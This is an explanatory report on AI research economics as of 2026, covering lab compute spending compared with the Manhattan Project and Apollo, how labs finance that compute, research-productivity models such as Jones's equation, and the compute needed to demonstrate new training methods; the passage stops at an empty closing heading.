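Deborah Stine compared the costs of the two best-known American crash programmes in a 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $22 billion over five years, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon, cost about $98 billion over fourteen. Prices have risen by about half since 2008. Each programme took about 0.4 percent of US GDP in its most expensive year.

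The other programmes in the table were far smaller. The Human Genome Project, which read out the full sequence of human DNA, cost the US government $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute. The European physics laboratory CERN spent about 6 billion Swiss francs on the Large Hadron Collider, its largest particle accelerator. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T and the inventor of the transistor, had no single goal or end date, so only a yearly figure makes sense. It spent between $1.5 billion and $2 billion a year in the early 1980s, shortly before AT&T's breakup.

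| Programme | Duration | Cost in 2025 dollars | Share of GDP in the peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $33 billion in total | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | $147 billion in total | 0.4% |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | $6 billion in total | 0.004% |
| Large Hadron Collider | about 1995–2008 | $8 billion in total | under 0.01% of member states' GDP |
| Bell Labs | 1925–1984 under AT&T | $5–7 billion a year in the early 1980s | about 0.05% |
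| OpenAI's research and development compute | 2026 | $25 billion, if half of the planned total | 0.08% |
| Five frontier labs' research compute | 2026 | $60–90 billion, rough estimate | 0.2–0.3% |

In dollars per year, AI spending is higher than anything else in the table. The five labs together are spending at least six times as much as Apollo did in an average year, and about ten times as much as Bell Labs did near its largest. OpenAI alone will spend more on research compute in 2026 than the Human Genome Project and the collider cost combined. As a share of the economy, though, AI research is still smaller than Apollo and the Manhattan Project were at their peaks. To match them, the labs would have to spend about $130 billion a year.

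The inflation adjustment can also change the gap. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society reconstructed Apollo's budget in 2022 and put the total at $257 billion in 2020 dollars. Dreier counted more of the programme's costs than Stine and used NASA's price index, which rises faster than general inflation. On that basis, Apollo cost more than $300 billion in today's money, over twice the amount in the table.

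Only part of the older programmes' spending went on the search for new methods. Most of the Manhattan Project's money built and ran the factories that produced uranium and plutonium. *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) attributes about 4 percent of the cost to the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, and a similar amount to other research and development. Together these come to less than $3 billion in 2025 dollars. Apollo's spending went largely on building and testing rockets and spacecraft from designs that engineers had settled early. If the comparison covers only the search for new methods, AI's lead in dollars is larger than the table shows, and its shortfall as a share of GDP may disappear.

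The United States spent about $940 billion on research and development in 2023, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, and the world spent close to $3 trillion. The labs' $60 billion to $90 billion would be 6 to 10 percent of the American total and 2 to 3 percent of the world's. AI's search effort is a record for the field and large for any single goal, but its share of national research is not unprecedented, since Apollo at its height took about a seventh of American research and development. Total capital expenditure on AI infrastructure is much larger, at $1 trillion, which is about as much as the United States spends on all research and development.

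### Revenue, share sales, debt and leases

Customers now pay for much of the labs' compute. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares the labs' run rates, which extend recent revenue to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, and Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Their combined run rate grew 3.5-fold in under eight months.

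Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. If that figure is comparable with the July run rate, revenue hardly grew in August and September.

Investors also provide some of the money for AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. On November 19 it sold shares worth about $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic may not receive all of that money, because the filing allows existing shareholders to sell alongside the company.

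Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter came mainly from an accounting rule, according to Fortune, which put the operating loss at $567 million. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could turn into shares, and it had to book a loss as those shares rose in value. Mowshowitz gives the same explanation for the even larger loss in the first half of the year, when Anthropic's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, blames computing costs for most of the third-quarter loss, but compute cost about $10 billion, well below revenue.

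Anthropic's future computing bills are much larger than its present ones. In December 2025 it planned to spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts up to $750 billion of compute commitments in the draft filing, including more than $160 billion for chips through Broadcom and about $110 billion each to Google and Amazon for cloud services. The amended filing of November 2 lists $895 billion of commitments, mostly for infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with a current compute bill of about $40 billion. Anthropic's cash and all the proceeds from its share sale would cover less than half of the amount due by 2030.

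Borrowing lets a lab use equipment long before it could afford to buy it. Epoch AI traced a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will use. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the chips, and Broadcom, which profits from supplying them, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, a difference that partly reflects the order in which lenders are repaid.

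Cloud companies use similar arrangements. Meta sold 80 percent of its Hyperion data center project to outside investors and leases the site back. The project has about $27 billion of debt against $30 billion of assets, and none of that debt appears on Meta's balance sheet. Meta signed five consecutive four-year leases and can leave after any of them, but it must then compensate the lenders if the site has lost too much value.

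### What could interrupt the money

For most of the boom, the big cloud companies could pay for construction out of operating cash flow, the cash from their ordinary business. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the combined capital expenditure of the five largest to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Further growth will then depend on lenders and shareholders as well as on the companies' profits. The March draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that outside capital will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion the cloud companies need from 2025 through 2028.

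*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judges the danger to the financial system moderate. It argues that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations. Earnings could fall short even while AI keeps improving, for instance if competition pushed prices down faster than customers increased their use. Anthropic warns in its filing that its customers mostly pay for what they use and many have no long-term contract. Its own payments for compute are much less flexible.

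Some contracts can be cancelled early. 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for servers and that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. That protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could also take back the capacity when chips are scarce.

High debt would make a downturn spread faster. On a project like Hyperion, where debt funds 90 percent of the assets, a 10 percent fall in value wipes out the owners' stake, and lenders bear any further losses. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that such structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, roughly half of it held by banks. If the boom ended, this debt could turn a fall in share prices like the one in 2001 into a banking crisis like the one in 2008, although Van Nieuwerburgh doesn't claim that AI is a bubble. Since at least 2018, people have expected private funding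 for AI to run out, but so far lenders have continued to provide it.

If funding tightened, AI labs would probably cut research into new methods before they cut the services customers pay for, because turning away users loses revenue immediately and postponing an experiment does not. Research's share of OpenAI's compute fell in 2025, but the research budget still rose because the total more than doubled. If the total had stayed flat, the same shift would have meant fewer experiments.

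## Whether more researchers produce more new ideas

The search for new ideas in AI takes researchers as well as compute for experiments, and both have grown quickly. No organization has a complete count of AI researchers, so the usual evidence is conference attendance, papers and lists of authors.

### How fast the field has grown

One of the longest records comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest of the three main machine learning conferences. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) puts attendance at about 600 scientists at the first conference in 1987 and about 35,000 people this December. Attendance was 1,676 in 2012, the year of AlexNet, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025). It grew about 4 percent a year up to 2012 and about 24 percent a year after that.

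Attendance grew by an average of 34 percent a year from 2012 to 2019 and 9 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, then by about a third in both 2025 and 2026. It is only a rough guide to the number of researchers, since recruiters and exhibitors come too. This year's conference is also easier to reach because it takes place in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

Submissions to NeurIPS have grown almost as fast, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts papers at five leading conferences, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts all types of AI publications in computer science.

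| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS attendance | 1,676 (2012) | about 35,000 (2026) | 24% |
| NeurIPS submissions | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% |
| Papers at five leading conferences | 1,206 (2014) | 12,026 (2024) | 26% |
| All AI publications | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) | 9% |

The five-conference figure slightly overstates growth because one of the five did not meet in 2014. Still, the leading conferences have clearly grown much faster than AI publishing as a whole, which rose only 6.3 percent in 2024. Some of their growth probably comes from researchers who used to publish elsewhere. More recent figures show no slowdown at the leading conferences. NeurIPS accepted 7,896 papers for its main track this year, about 50 percent more than in 2025. ICLR, another of the three main conferences, received 19,797 submissions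 for its 2026 meeting, according to *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a post on the CSPaper forum.

Computer science in general is growing faster than most of science. *Reproducibility* (2025) finds that the number of papers in information and computer science rose by 72 percent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26 percent in biomedical and clinical research.

Estimates of the number of AI researchers vary enormously with the definition. Stanford HAI's 2025 figures for AI authors and inventors in 21 countries add up to about 520,000 people, including 220,520 in the United States. The figures leave out China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country. They also include people who released a dataset or a model, so many of those counted are not looking for new methods. In 2025, NeurIPS recruited a much narrower group of 21,921 technical reviewers to judge new work.

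Papers are also an uncertain measure of ideas. One NeurIPS track rejected 178 of 969 submissions this year after a check for AI-written text. If teams grow, the number of researchers can also rise faster than the number of projects. Sokolov and Kogan found that 21 percent of NeurIPS papers about AI agents had ten or more authors, compared with 7 percent of all papers at the conference.

### The idea production equation

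The simplified version of Charles Jones's equation given earlier left out duplicated work. The full version, in the usual notation, is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the level of technology (T in the simplified version), and L is the number of researchers (R), which could include AI systems that do research. The constant δ and the exponent φ mean the same as before.

The new exponent, λ, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of ideas. λ is below 1 when teams often make the same discovery, and at 3/4, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 68 percent. Secrecy between labs probably lowers λ, but a large community can raise it, since researchers learn from one another.

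Earlier discoveries can use up the easiest ideas, but they can also help later research. For example, a researcher can now build and train a neural network in an afternoon with software that others wrote. If this help outweighs the loss of easy ideas, φ is above zero, and each researcher adds more to A than a predecessor did.

Progress in percentage terms can slow down even then. If φ is 0.5 and technology has improved fourfold, each researcher adds twice as much as before. But the total is now four times as large, so the percentage gain is only half what it was. This is why steady progress needs ever more researchers whenever φ is below 1. If their number grows at a rate n, the percentage rate of progress, g, settles at

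g = λ · n / (1−φ)

With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, a research force that grows 10 percent a year supports progress of 20 percent a year.

### Chips, crops and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage rate of progress. It defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers, which is spending on research and development divided by the average earnings of university-educated men. This measure counts laboratory equipment as well as people, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers, who usually earn less.

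Their best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world and found that effective research effort had risen 18-fold by 2014. Since the rate of progress hadn't changed, research productivity had fallen 18-fold, or by half about every ten years.

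The increase depends on which research the economists count. Effort rises 8-fold if they count only the part of each company's budget that seems to concern semiconductors, and 347-fold if they count only Intel. But Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so the larger figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

These results also imply a φ of roughly 0.8, if λ is 1. Chip density doubled between 21 and 22 times while the effort behind it grew 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. Ideas for better chips became harder to find quite slowly relative to how much the chips improved. The total decline in productivity is so large because the chips improved so much.

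Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments for cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 percent of the companies they studied. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), a follow-up cited on the blog Nintil, applied the method outside the United States and also found a decline.

Research productivity could fall in each of these cases without falling overall if researchers move on to new technologies when ideas for the old ones run out, as they moved from steam power to electricity and then to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at the American economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold, while the economy's productivity growth has fallen by a factor of slightly less than two. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, or by half roughly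 every 13 years, despite the new technologies.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their title could have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A chip engineer in 2014 added far more transistors per year than one in 1971, but counts as 18 times less productive by this measure. Percentages are still a sensible measure for AI breakthroughs, because a breakthrough has to lift AI above its earlier trend, and the trend in algorithmic progress is already exponential.

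None of these cases is about AI. Chip designers work on a narrow product that is close to physical limits, while AI researchers may have many more directions to explore. That would make φ higher for AI than for chips, but φ would have to reach 1 before a constant number of researchers could sustain steady progress.

### What 20 percent growth would buy

If AI's research effort grows 20 percent a year, close to the growth in NeurIPS submissions, it will be 6.2 times as large after ten years. If research productivity halves every 13 years, as in the American economy, it will fall to 59 percent of its starting value over the same period. The rate of new ideas is the product of the two, so it would be about 3.6 times as high as at the start.

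This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that productivity falls at the same rate however fast a field grows. Ideas get harder to find because researchers have already found the easier ones, and a field that grows faster uses those up sooner. The 13-year figure comes from an economy in which research effort grew by only 4.3 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in chip research fell so quickly because the industry expanded its research so much.

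Jones's equation can correct for this. It implies that the rate of progress itself changes as follows:

growth of g = λ · n − (1−φ) · g

The first term measures how much additional researchers speed up progress. The second measures how much the ideas already found slow it down, and this effect grows as progress speeds up. In the table, λ is 1 and productivity initially falls at the 13-year rate, then falls faster if researchers find ideas faster.

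| Years from start | Search effort | Pace of new ideas if productivity follows the calendar | Pace of new ideas if productivity follows past discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 38 | 13 | 3.2 |

In the corrected calculation, productivity falls to 40 percent of its starting value after ten years, compared with 59 percent in the simple calculation. The difference then becomes much larger. The simple calculation sets no limit on the pace of new ideas, but the corrected one limits it to 3.4 times its starting value, because at that pace productivity falls as fast as research effort grows.

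The speed-up occurs because effort starts to grow faster than it did before year zero. If a field's effort had already been growing by 20 percent a year for decades, the push and the drag would be equal from the start, and ten more years of the same growth would produce no acceleration. Judging by the NeurIPS figures, the number of AI researchers grew slowly until about 2012 and has since grown at roughly the rate in the example, so part of the gain has probably already happened. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander similarly assumes that growth in a field normally keeps the time between advances about the same.

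### Whether AI research has become too uniform

In Jones's equation, 10,000 researchers working on the same problem count as much as 10,000 working on different ones. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that this is a mistake, because new ideas come from combining existing ones, and a field that converges on one approach loses the ideas it needs for the next. They compare this to the loss of skills in Tasmania. After rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia, its people gradually lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing, which some researchers attribute to the small number of people who could learn and pass on each skill. AI has a huge number of researchers, but Lu and colleagues argue that the variety of their ideas can still shrink.

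Their data cover 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each paper, software picked the ten words that best distinguished its abstract from others. The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the field's attention was spread over these keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword appears in the same number of papers and close to 1 if a few keywords dominate. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Citations also became more concentrated after 2017, but this trend has eased slightly.

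Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors. They assigned each author's work in each year to one of three subfields (AI, systems or theory) and counted the switches between them. Almost 54 percent of about 919,000 switches were into AI. The people most likely to move into AI had published more than most of their colleagues. Lu and colleagues describe them as mid-career, but the likelihood of moving peaks about 32 years after a researcher's first publication, which is late in most careers.

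The most important finding for future breakthroughs concerns the pool of ideas in use. Lu and colleagues treat every noun in a paper's title or abstract as an idea. A noun enters the active pool once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. It leaves if it falls short of that standard for three years, and it can re-enter later.

After each breakthrough, this pool grew quickly and then began to level off. The curve that Lu and colleagues fitted had a higher ceiling each time, so breakthroughs did make room for more ideas. But the pool then shrank below that ceiling, slightly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. After large language models took off in 2022, the pool began to bend downward before it had reached the new ceiling. AI did better than the rest of computer science, with more new ideas and fewer dead ones. In other subfields, the share of new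 ideas fell below its level before 2012. Lu and colleagues see this as a danger for AI too, because its next breakthrough may need ideas from outside the dominant approach.

They report similar cycles in structural biology, where the breakthroughs were cryo-electron microscopy (a way of imaging frozen molecules) and AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes).

Peer review may make the concentration worse. Several AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more papers. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom wrote far more than the others. The five came to dominate reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. The researchers present this as an illustration of what could happen, not a forecast. They also found that reviewers' confidence in their judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5.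 Low confidence need not narrow a field, because if acceptance is becoming more random, as they suggest, some unusual papers will get in that confident reviewers would have rejected.

### How strong the evidence is

Although 54 percent of switches between subfields end in AI, this share doesn't show how many researchers AI gained on balance. If everyone who switched moved back and forth between AI and another subfield, half of all switches would end in AI, only slightly below the reported share, and AI would gain nobody. Lu and colleagues do find that AI had a net gain every year. The boundary of AI is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues classify more than 55 percent of computer science papers in 2025 as AI, while Stanford HAI gets 41 percent for 2024 from the same database with a different classifier.

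The break in 2017 is more convincing. The coefficient hardly moved between 1990 and 2017, even though computer science grew a great deal and a larger collection of papers can look more unequal simply because it contains more rare words. The break remains with five or fifteen keywords per paper instead of ten.

Counting nouns is a weak way to measure ideas. "Transformer" was a common word in electrical engineering long before 2017, so one of the decade's most important ideas would not have counted as a new noun. "ChatGPT" does count, although it names a product rather than a method. Old ideas can also seem to disappear when researchers rename them. Lu and colleagues got similar results with a second noun-finding program and with phrases in place of single words. Those checks show that the software works consistently, but not that a change in vocabulary is a change in ideas.

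The decline is harder to explain away because a noun must appear in at least ten papers to count. As a field publishes more, more nouns should reach that minimum, so a drop in their number suggests that something has changed, even if part of the change is only in how people write.

The record since 2022 is much too short to support a conclusion, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They downloaded their data in December 2025, and because databases often add papers months after publication, some recent papers may be missing. Missing papers would hide new nouns and could make rarely used ones appear dead, which would bend the curve downward at the end. Many researchers also now write their abstracts with the help of language models, and this may change which nouns appear.

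A larger gap is the work that labs don't publish. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced almost 92 percent of the notable AI models of 2025 but only about 11 percent of AI papers in 2024. They accounted for 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, but only 6 of the top 100 in 2024. When a lab stops publishing a line of research, its vocabulary may disappear from the papers even though the work goes on. Secrecy could therefore explain some of the apparent loss of ideas since 2022. The labs' private research could also be even more uniform than their published research, and there is no way to tell from the papers which is true.

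The narrowing has not stopped AI from improving. It began in 2017, and both large language models and reasoning models came later. Lu and colleagues would answer that a field can make a lot of progress with its current approach while losing the variety it needs to find a different one. To test that, researchers would have to see whether the next new approach arrives late, and there have been only three cycles to compare.

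Published topics still change quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that language models and image-generating diffusion models surged at the leading conferences between 2017 and 2025, while reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, grew steadily. Sokolov and Kogan found that coding agents more than doubled their share of papers between April and December 2026. Over the same months, the share of papers on chain-of-thought, in which models write out intermediate steps, fell by about 40 percent. Only 3.4 percent of this year's NeurIPS papers were about AI agents of any kind. No single fashion of this kind dominates the field, but many of these topics are different uses of the same underlying technology, so they are weak evidence about the supply of alternatives to it.

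### More companies than ideas, or ideas in reserve

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, thinks AI companies have become too similar. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit," and argued that the success of scaling had led everyone to do the same thing. He also expects diminishing returns from adding identical researchers, because research needs people who think differently. In Jones's equation, λ would then depend on how much researchers differ, and it would be low in a field that hired thousands of people with the same training and the same plan.

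Alexander agrees that frontier labs avoid new paradigms while scaling works, but he thinks this would cause little delay. He says the labs already have proposals for other approaches "lying around" and would spend a few confused months trying them if scaling stopped working.

The history of neural networks gives some support to both sides. The basic idea dates from the 1950s, so it had already been proposed long before deep learning took off around 2012. But it survived those decades only because a small group of researchers kept working on it after most of the field had given up. Alexander could reply that the main obstacle was weak computers, and Sutskever gives the same reason for why good ideas from the 1990s failed to convince anyone. Labs now have far more computing power, and Sutskever doubts that proving a new idea takes the largest amounts of it.

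The disagreement then depends on how good the unused proposals are. A list of untested suggestions is worth much less than a method a team has spent several years developing, and Alexander gives no examples of the labs' unused proposals. Lu and colleagues add that neither citation data nor peer review can reliably identify the research that will start the next cycle. A lab with fifty proposals might have to develop many of them before it found one that worked. Outsiders can't inspect the proposals either. When Patel asked how machines might learn as efficiently as people do, Sutskever claimed to have ideas but declined to explain them, because companies no longer discuss all their ideas freely.

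By November 2025, investors had put $3 billion into Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which is pursuing a different technical approach and has no product to distract it. That is only about an eighth of the $25 billion that OpenAI alone may spend on research and development compute in 2026. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever expects 2026 to begin a new "age of research" after five years of scaling.

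## How much computing power it takes to find a new idea

Thinking of a new method takes almost no computing power. Showing that it works in a small model takes some, and confirming that it still works in a model of record size can take as much as a final training run. The labs' large research budgets therefore matter a great deal if researchers can recognize a good method only in very large models. If a small model is enough, small teams can find breakthroughs too, and the budgets add less than their size suggests.

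### Sutskever and Patel on research compute

In their November 2025 interview, Patel asked Sutskever whether a new age of research would still need tremendous amounts of compute. Sutskever replied that AlexNet was built on two GPUs, the type of chip most labs use for training. He said no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he thought equal to about two of today's. He also suggested that the reasoning in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had not needed record amounts of compute.

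Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that researchers adopted it because it kept working with more and more compute. He asked how Sutskever's company, if it had fifty ideas, would know which was the next transformer without the compute that other frontier labs have.

Sutskever accepted the history but disagreed with the conclusion, because he thinks a company doing something different can prove its idea well below the maximum scale. He said the gap in research compute between his company and its rivals is smaller than the gap in funding, since the rivals spend so much on serving users and split the rest among many projects. Patel pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Sutskever's company had raised in total.

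Much of the disagreement is about which stage counts as proof. Sutskever's examples are first demonstrations, and Patel is asking about confirmation.

### What published ideas cost to demonstrate

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to first demonstrate new AI methods. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow AI research by capping compute. He traced 36 methods used to pretrain two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's V3, to the papers that introduced them. Pretraining is the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each paper, Barnett added up the estimated compute used to train every model, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined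 speed of the chips the researchers used.

The transformer paper's experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, about five times as much as its largest model. According to Barnett, they ran on a single machine with eight GPUs, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of an H100's. One H100 could repeat them in 28 hours at 40 percent of its top speed, which Barnett takes to be 10¹⁵ operations per second, half of what the chip reaches with 8-bit numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, cites a price of $73 for three hours on eight H100s, or about $3 per chip-hour. At that price, repeating the experiments would cost about $80.

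| Method | Year | Purpose | Compute in the published experiments (FLOP) | Cost at $3 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $40 |
| Transformer | 2017 | network design | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $80 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | speeds up the transformer's attention step | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,300 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | saves memory when a model is in use | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $4,000 |
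| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | divide compute between model size and data | 1.1 × 10²³ | $220,000 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | $800,000 |

About half of the 36 methods took less than 10²¹ FLOP, an amount of computing that would cost roughly $2,000. Barnett also finds that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the methods.

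These two results somewhat understate the computing power that research needed. Nine of the methods needed almost no training compute because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors did not have to train a model to check its quality. But some inventors needed very large clusters to test the speed. One method, a 2021 technique for spreading training over many chips, ran on hardware equal to about 480 H100s. Only about a third of the methods on Barnett's list stayed within both limits. The list has no hardware figure for 13 methods, including ten of the twelve that used the most compute.

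Barnett counts only the experiments that appear in the papers, which leaves out the cost of failed ideas. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, told Patel in *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer* that even a brilliant idea in machine learning has about a 2 percent chance of working. If it takes fifty attempts to get one success, a $2,000 demonstration costs $100,000 once the failures are included, which a university laboratory can still afford.

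The compute used to find a new method grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding the nine methods that needed almost no training. At that rate, the typical method in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2 million of chip time.

Larger research budgets therefore don't buy proportionally more tests. OpenAI's budget for research and development compute grew about 1.8-fold in 2025. If each dollar also bought 49 percent more computing power, as the recent trend in chips suggests, its research compute grew about 2.7-fold, but the number of tests it could afford hardly changed. If the budget reaches $25 billion in 2026, that number could rise by about 60 percent, or by less since chip rental prices have risen.

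However, the trend reflects how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. People with large clusters tend to run large experiments, and Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would test ideas in smaller models and stop unpromising runs earlier.

Barnett left out post-training, the training that follows pretraining, which is a serious gap because reasoning models came from it. In mid-2025 Barnett thought post-training research might need smaller experiments, since post-training then used much less compute than pretraining, but warned that this could change. By November, Sutskever had heard that labs were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Post-training experiments also start from an already trained model, so they can use little compute themselves even when the idea depends on a very expensive model.

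### Improvements that grow with scale

A demonstration that takes little compute is useful only if its result also holds for large models. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient in their use of training compute between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer with the LSTM, started from the problem that known inventions did not seem to explain such a large gain.

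In the first experiments, researchers removed one component at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than half, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the changes together made training only 7.9 times more efficient.

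They then trained models of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The improvements made to transformers since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every size, unlike the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. For that switch, the researchers fitted these formulas, where C is training compute in FLOP:

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

The larger exponent means the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The table applies the formulas to four experiments. The last column shows how many times as much compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer.

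| Compute for each model (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Extra compute the LSTM needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7.24 | 7.23 | 1.05 times |
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 15 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 4.02 | 3.37 | 220 times |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.68 | 3,200 times |

A researcher who compared the two designs only at 10¹³ FLOP would see a difference of 0.01, which could easily be due to chance, and might drop the transformer. With a billion times more compute, the researcher would see that it was one of the most valuable inventions in the field. Only the second row is within the range of the fitted data, so the other rows illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute typical of 2017.

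The estimated total gain since the LSTM, extrapolated to 2023, is 3,360-fold. The switch to early transformers contributed 352-fold, better division of compute between model size and data contributed 3.7-fold, and everything else contributed 2.6-fold. The first two gains grow with scale and make up 88 percent of the total, measured in doublings because the gains multiply.

The total gain is very uncertain. Varying the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two changes that grow with scale account for most of the gain in all cases.

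### When small experiments mislead

Testing a method at several small sizes is a better guide than testing it at one, because it shows whether the method's advantage grows with size. It can also take little computing power. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs from 2017, but they had the advantage of already knowing which design would win and how to tune it.

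Without hindsight, researchers can draw the wrong conclusion even from a careful study of small models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a bigger model. With 100 times as much compute, a lab following their rule would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and text should grow about equally, which means roughly ten times each for the same increase in compute. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan and colleagues had tested.

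The mistake was hard to notice because the better rule saves little compute in small training runs. According to the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it saves only about a sixth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but nearly three-quarters at the 2023 level. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took two years because it mattered little until models grew large, and because finding it required training many large models. According to Barnett's list, the Chinchilla experiments used about a third as much compute as training GPT-3.

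Some useful methods have no measurable benefit in a small experiment. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that many changes to model design helped mainly by making very large runs possible. For example, a technique that stops training from breaking down across thousands of chips fixes a problem that small runs don't have.

Testing only on small models can also lead a lab to adopt a method that harms its largest one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites research which found that filtering low-quality text out of training data helped when compute was scarce, but that with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

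Reinforcement learning may depend on scale for a different reason. A model learns from its successes, so it must sometimes succeed before it can improve. A large model that solves a problem once in ten attempts has about an 81 percent chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts. For a small model that solves it once in ten thousand, the chance is 0.16 percent, so the same method appears useless. Forethought thinks post-training gains probably grow with scale but finds no conclusive evidence.

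### What researchers found in 2026

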